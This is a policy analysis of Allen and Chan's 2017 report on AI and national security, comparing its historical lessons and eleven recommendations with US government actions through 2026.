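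Zaidi and Dafoe list the role of private companies as a major difference between AI and early nuclear technology. In 2017 Allen and Chan saw tension between the US government and some leading AI laboratories. The next year thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. By 2025 Google had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and the leading AI companies were taking defense contracts. But in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

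Cryptography became a point of conflict again in December 2026, when the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine later work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. As of December 4, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

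*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. interstice (2026) reposted the article on the forum LessWrong and highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some leading models.

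If these accounts are right, the government tried to restrain research before there was a product to sell, which the old export rules could not do. It could try this only because the companies came forward. A pause by two or three American companies does not bind anyone else, and the government's earlier voluntary agreement with universities and companies on encryption did not last.

### Safety needs its own organizations

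Allen and Chan argue that safety improves when the government sets formal goals and gives a dedicated organization enough money, talent and authority to meet them. They write that this held in "all cases", but they name such organizations for only three of the four technologies.

Allen and Chan contrast accidents involving nuclear weapons with the record of the Navy's nuclear submarines. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps toward detonation. The Navy, whose reactor program Admiral Hyman Rickover ran with unusually strict control over design and training, reports no reactor accident in its history. Organization probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air around the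 clock during the 1960s and ended these flights in 1968 after a crash in Greenland. Some of the later improvement came from flying fewer bombs.

The loss of the nuclear submarine USS Thresher complicates the Navy's good record. It sank on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, after which the reactor shut down and the crew could not surface. Rickover's office controlled the reactor, but no similarly strict program covered the rest of the submarine.

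The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Better technology may account for some of the change, but the submarine record is still stronger evidence for the lesson than the contrast with bombers, because the service and the kind of vessel were the same before and after SUBSAFE.

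The airline figures support the lesson less clearly. By Allen and Chan's numbers, flying became twice as safe between 1930 and 1950, and about 99 times safer between 1950 and 2012. That works out to roughly 3.5 percent a year before 1950 and 7.7 percent after. But federal regulation of aviation began in 1926, so flying was also regulated during the period of slower progress.

Allen and Chan could reply that an organization needs adequate authority and resources, which came later. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. In 1967 it added a separate board to investigate accidents. But jet engines, radar and weather forecasting improved over the same decades, and we cannot separate their effects from those of regulation using the totals.

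AI also differs from submarines and airliners in that a safety organization would have to deal with deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Unlike a cracked pipe, a hacker adapts to get past inspection, which is one reason decades of government work on cybersecurity have not produced a safety record like the airlines'. Zaidi and Dafoe think even AI accidents are likely to be harder to manage than nuclear ones, because bombs and power plants are not complex adaptive systems.

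### Interests change with the technology

Allen and Chan's last lesson is that the government should change its policy when a technology's profile changes, and try to shape that profile in its favor. They write that the falling cost and complexity of biological weapons led the United States to voluntarily stop developing them.

Cost mattered in 1969 mostly because poorer countries could copy American weapons, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. There is little evidence that a sudden fall in cost prompted the decision. Military planners also doubted the value of weapons that acted slowly and depended on the weather. Public anger contributed too, especially after thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve-agent test in Utah in 1968.

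Nuclear weapons made it easier for Nixon to give up biological weapons. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need biological weapons as a deterrent. Military AI has no obvious substitute, which makes a similar renunciation less likely even if AI becomes cheap enough to help weaker rivals.

Allen and Chan use stealth aircraft to show that a government can also change the offense/defense balance by investing in the right technology. American stealth aircraft made expensive air defenses much less useful. The theory behind them came partly from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who published it in 1962. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used a translation in the 1970s. Since both countries had the theory, the American advantage came from computing, manufacturing and money. That advantage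 lasted a long time but was not permanent. Serbian forces shot down a stealth aircraft in 1999, and China put its own stealth fighter into service in 2017.

Allen observed that AI, unlike stealth aircraft, might be cheap and widely available, which is a good reason to doubt that the United States could repeat this success across AI as a whole. It could still invest in uses that favor defenders even after others copy them. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest to build AI systems that automatically find and repair software flaws, and it aimed to make the winning tools public. Attackers can also use such tools to look for flaws, but a software company can run them before it releases its product.

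## The eleven recommendations and their influence on US policy

Allen and Chan group their eleven recommendations under their three goals. Four concern leadership, three concern peaceful use and four concern catastrophic risks. Most are requests for studies, money or new offices, and none would by itself restrict what a private company may do.

### Preserving leadership

Allen and Chan want the Department of Defense to run war games about AI, pay for long-term strategic analysis, and direct its research money to areas where an advantage would last. They also want the military and the intelligence agencies to invest heavily in "counter-AI", which means exploiting weaknesses in an adversary's machine learning systems and protecting one's own.

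The war games are meant to find disruptive innovations before a rival does. A disruptive innovation starts out worse than existing equipment by the standards users care about, so established organizations tend to dismiss it. A small drone, for example, is slower than a fighter jet and carries less, so an air force that judges aircraft by speed and payload has little reason to want one. In a war game, the officers who play the enemy only have to beat the American force, so they are freer to try small drones. Nextgov reported that Allen told the Reddit audience that widely available AI could make obsolete much of what the US military "loves about itself". The Congressional Research Service recorded a similar worry in 2018, that the armed services might reject AI that threatened their favorite hardware. But game designers have to assume how well the AI works, so war games are better for producing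 ideas than for deciding what to buy.

Allen and Chan propose a "RAND Corporation for AI" to do strategic analysis. RAND is a nonprofit research organization that began with Air Force money after the Second World War, and its analysts worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. Officials could not rely on experience because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. Allen and Chan think military AI presents a similar problem, and they want several groups working on it because the members of a single group could easily share a mistaken assumption.

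For their advice on research spending, Allen and Chan borrowed questions that IARPA asked people proposing research. How long would a major rival, or a terrorist group, need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? If the technology leaked, would the United States regret having developed it? Could a foreign intelligence service misread the program? Could researchers develop a defense first, or make the technology harder to steal and copy? IARPA also asked which outside critics could test the answers.

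EternalBlue, a tool the NSA had used to break into Windows computers, illustrates the question about leaks. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and in May somebody built it into the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals. A tool like this could be valuable while secret and still fail IARPA's test. The test's weakness is that the people who answer the questions want the funding, so the outside critics are important.

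### Supporting peaceful use

Allen and Chan want more money for basic AI research at DARPA, IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. They also want the Pentagon to publish a formal request for information on dual-use AI, so that companies can describe what they have and learn what the government needs.

The last recommendation under this goal is to give more money to In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit firm that the CIA helped set up in 1999 to invest in startups whose products intelligence agencies might use. To show how small the firm is, Allen and Chan compare its $120 million a year with a budget of $75 billion. They give the share as 0.0016 percent, but the correct figure is 0.16 percent. That is still small, though we can't tell from the firm's size whether more money would produce better investments.

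### Managing catastrophic risks

Allen and Chan think a general ban on military AI is probably impossible, so they ask the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department to study which uses the United States should try to restrict by treaty. Based on their reading of the nuclear and aviation record, they also want the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to set up dedicated AI safety organizations. They recommend that NIST and the NSA look for technical ways to counter AI-enabled forgery.

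DARPA would fund fail-safe technology and what Allen and Chan call "safety-for-performance" research. Countries and companies in a race are tempted to skip safety measures that slow them down, but they will adopt ones that make their systems work better. One example is training with human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version in June 2017 in which people compare samples of an AI's behavior and the system learns from their choices. AI companies later used the method, without regulators requiring it, to make chatbots less likely to produce harmful text and better at following instructions. But a better product also attracts users and investment, which can speed up the race. And some precautions, such as delaying a release for more testing, slow developers down without improving performance.

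### Evidence of influence

Many later policies resemble these recommendations, but the resemblance could have several causes. The evidence falls into three grades:

- **Citation:** an official document cites the report for the idea. This is the strongest evidence, although officials sometimes add a citation after making up their minds.
- **Career:** Allen or Matheny took a post in an organization that worked on the idea.
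- **Match:** a later policy resembles the recommendation, with no other known connection.

A match between a recommendation and later policy is weak evidence of influence, because other people were making similar proposals. In June 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for better testing of autonomous systems and for preparation against adversaries' use of them. That October the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory group, recommended a Pentagon center for AI. The same month, the White House published a research plan that made the safety and security of AI one of its seven strategies. Matheny co-led that plan, so he held some of these ideas before Allen and Chan wrote for him.

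The clearest citations come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress. Its April 2018 report cites Allen and Chan in ten footnotes, on topics such as dual use, cheap drones and the theft of software, but none of the footnotes cites their chapter of recommendations. CRS called the lack of an independent body to set and enforce AI safety standards perhaps the most immediate policy concern among analysts. This is close to Allen and Chan's view, but CRS credited the point to Mike Garris, an official at NIST. CRS also interviewed Matheny in October 2017, so his views could have reached Congress without Allen and Chan's report. In its November 2020 update, CRS still cited Allen and Chan on dual use and still listed the missing safety body as a concern. People advising Congress therefore used the analysis, but the citations don't connect it to any of the eleven policies.

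### Where Matheny and Allen went

Matheny left IARPA in 2018. He became founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*. CSET, which opened in 2019, is the new organization that most resembles a "RAND Corporation for AI". Allen and Chan wanted the Pentagon to fund such an organization, but CSET's initial $55 million came from a private foundation, Open Philanthropy. Matheny then led White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). He was still its president in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

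By then, RAND had become a center of AI policy research. It reviewed the Pentagon's readiness for AI in 2019, before Matheny arrived. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the reporting rules for powerful AI models in President Biden's October executive order.

Congress created the commission in 2018. Its 2020 *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* lists Matheny among the fifteen commissioners. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the United States to declare that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Biden administration adopted a version of this policy in 2022. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

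This is the most important policy linked to the report through someone's career, but the link is weak. Allen and Chan had asked for a study of possible treaties, and the statement is not a treaty and inspectors cannot check it. Matheny had one of fifteen votes on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and had left the White House more than two years before the statement. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* begins "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security, which is hard to reconcile with drawing lessons from four historical cases. The commission also had its own experts on technology investment, since its members included Christopher Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, and Gilman Louie, who had been the firm's first chief executive.

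In September 2019, Allen became chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in June 2018 to speed up its use of AI. CNAS's announcement, *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019), cited his report on China's AI strategy as evidence of his expertise. He later became the center's director of strategy and policy. According to CSIS (2022), the Washington think tank that hired him next, he oversaw the Pentagon's AI strategy in that post and developed ways to govern AI and apply ethical rules to it. Allen told senators in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* that his duties also included industry engagement and foreign affairs.

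These duties overlap with several recommendations, but the JAIC existed before Allen arrived, and the Defense Innovation Board had proposed something like it before he and Chan published. His later influence may owe more to his work on export controls, which are not among the eleven recommendations. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a profile for a semiconductor conference, highlights his CSIS reports on the subject and quotes *The Economist* as placing them close to the center of US policymaking. By 2026 Allen had founded a research firm, Decision Tree Research.

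### The recommendations compared with later policy

| Recommendation | Nearest later policy | Evidence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI war games | Swarm Forge, a project to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Match | Part of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy |
| Long-term strategic analysis | CSET; RAND's AI research | Career (Matheny) | Both active, but private money started CSET |
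| Research spending on lasting advantages | Pentagon AI strategy | Career (Allen) | New strategy puts speed first |
| Counter-AI | DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI programs; NSA's AI Security Center | Match | Defensive work is public; offensive work is mostly secret |
| More basic research | DARPA's $2 billion AI campaign, 2018 | Match | White House sought deep cuts at the National Science Foundation |
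| Request for information on dual-use AI | Tradewind, a program that began at the JAIC and lets companies pitch AI products | Career (Allen), weak | A marketplace instead of a single request |
| More money for In-Q-Tel | Growth of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology | Match | Pentagon money went mainly to a different body |
| Study of treaty limits | US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Career (Matheny), loose | No treaty |
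| Safety organizations | JAIC work on AI ethics; US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Career (Allen) for the JAIC; match for the institute | Institute has a new name and a narrower focus |
| Fail-safe and safety-for-performance research | DARPA's Assured Autonomy program | Match | DARPA still funds work on trustworthy AI |
| Countering forgery | NIST guidance on synthetic media, 2024 | Match | President Trump revoked the order behind it |

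The counter-AI recommendation matches later policy most completely. Researchers had known for several years that small changes to an image could fool a machine learning system. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek told Allen about stickers that could make a system mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA's GARD program developed open-source defenses, some with researchers at Google, and gave its tools to the office that had absorbed the JAIC. IARPA's TrojAI, which looks for hidden triggers planted in AI models, began after Matheny had left. The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023. These efforts are what Allen and Chan wanted on defense, but the government would probably have undertaken them anyway because of the published research on fooling image classifiers.

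Some programs that look like results of the report started too early for it to have had much influence. DARPA's Media Forensics program, which developed software to detect manipulated images and video, began in 2016. Allen's office later used its work, as he told Turek, but the 2017 report could not have prompted the program. DARPA asked for proposals on Assured Autonomy in August 2017, a month after Allen and Chan published, which was too soon for their advice to have made much difference.

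Unclassified Pentagon spending on AI rose from about $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the two figures are hard to compare. The later one includes autonomy, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020 that the armed services were using different definitions of AI. Neither figure separates out the basic research that Allen and Chan wanted to expand.

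### What the government dropped or reversed

Most of the reversals affected safety and long-term analysis. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to submit reports and NIST to study synthetic media. NIST's guidance remained published, but the order no longer supported further work. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center continued to test models but concentrated on standards and national security.

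The Pentagon also weakened two offices that could have done some of what Allen and Chan recommended. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, whose summer study had supplied their framework, and asked for a plan to rebuild it. Two months later he cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Allen and Chan had hoped that safety research would save officials from having to choose between those two risks.

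In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that might match or exceed people at most tasks. The committee's work includes long-term analysis and human control of AI, so it fits Allen and Chan's advice better than the JAIC, whose main purpose was AI adoption.

The newest safety policy, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, applies to companies. Trump published it on September 29, 2026, and "super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day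 of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Allen and Chan wanted safety organizations inside the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, with enough authority to change how those agencies use AI. An audit of OpenAI's controls would not show whether an intelligence agency tests a model properly before relying on it. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would come closer to the 2017 recommendation if it had authority over the government's own systems.
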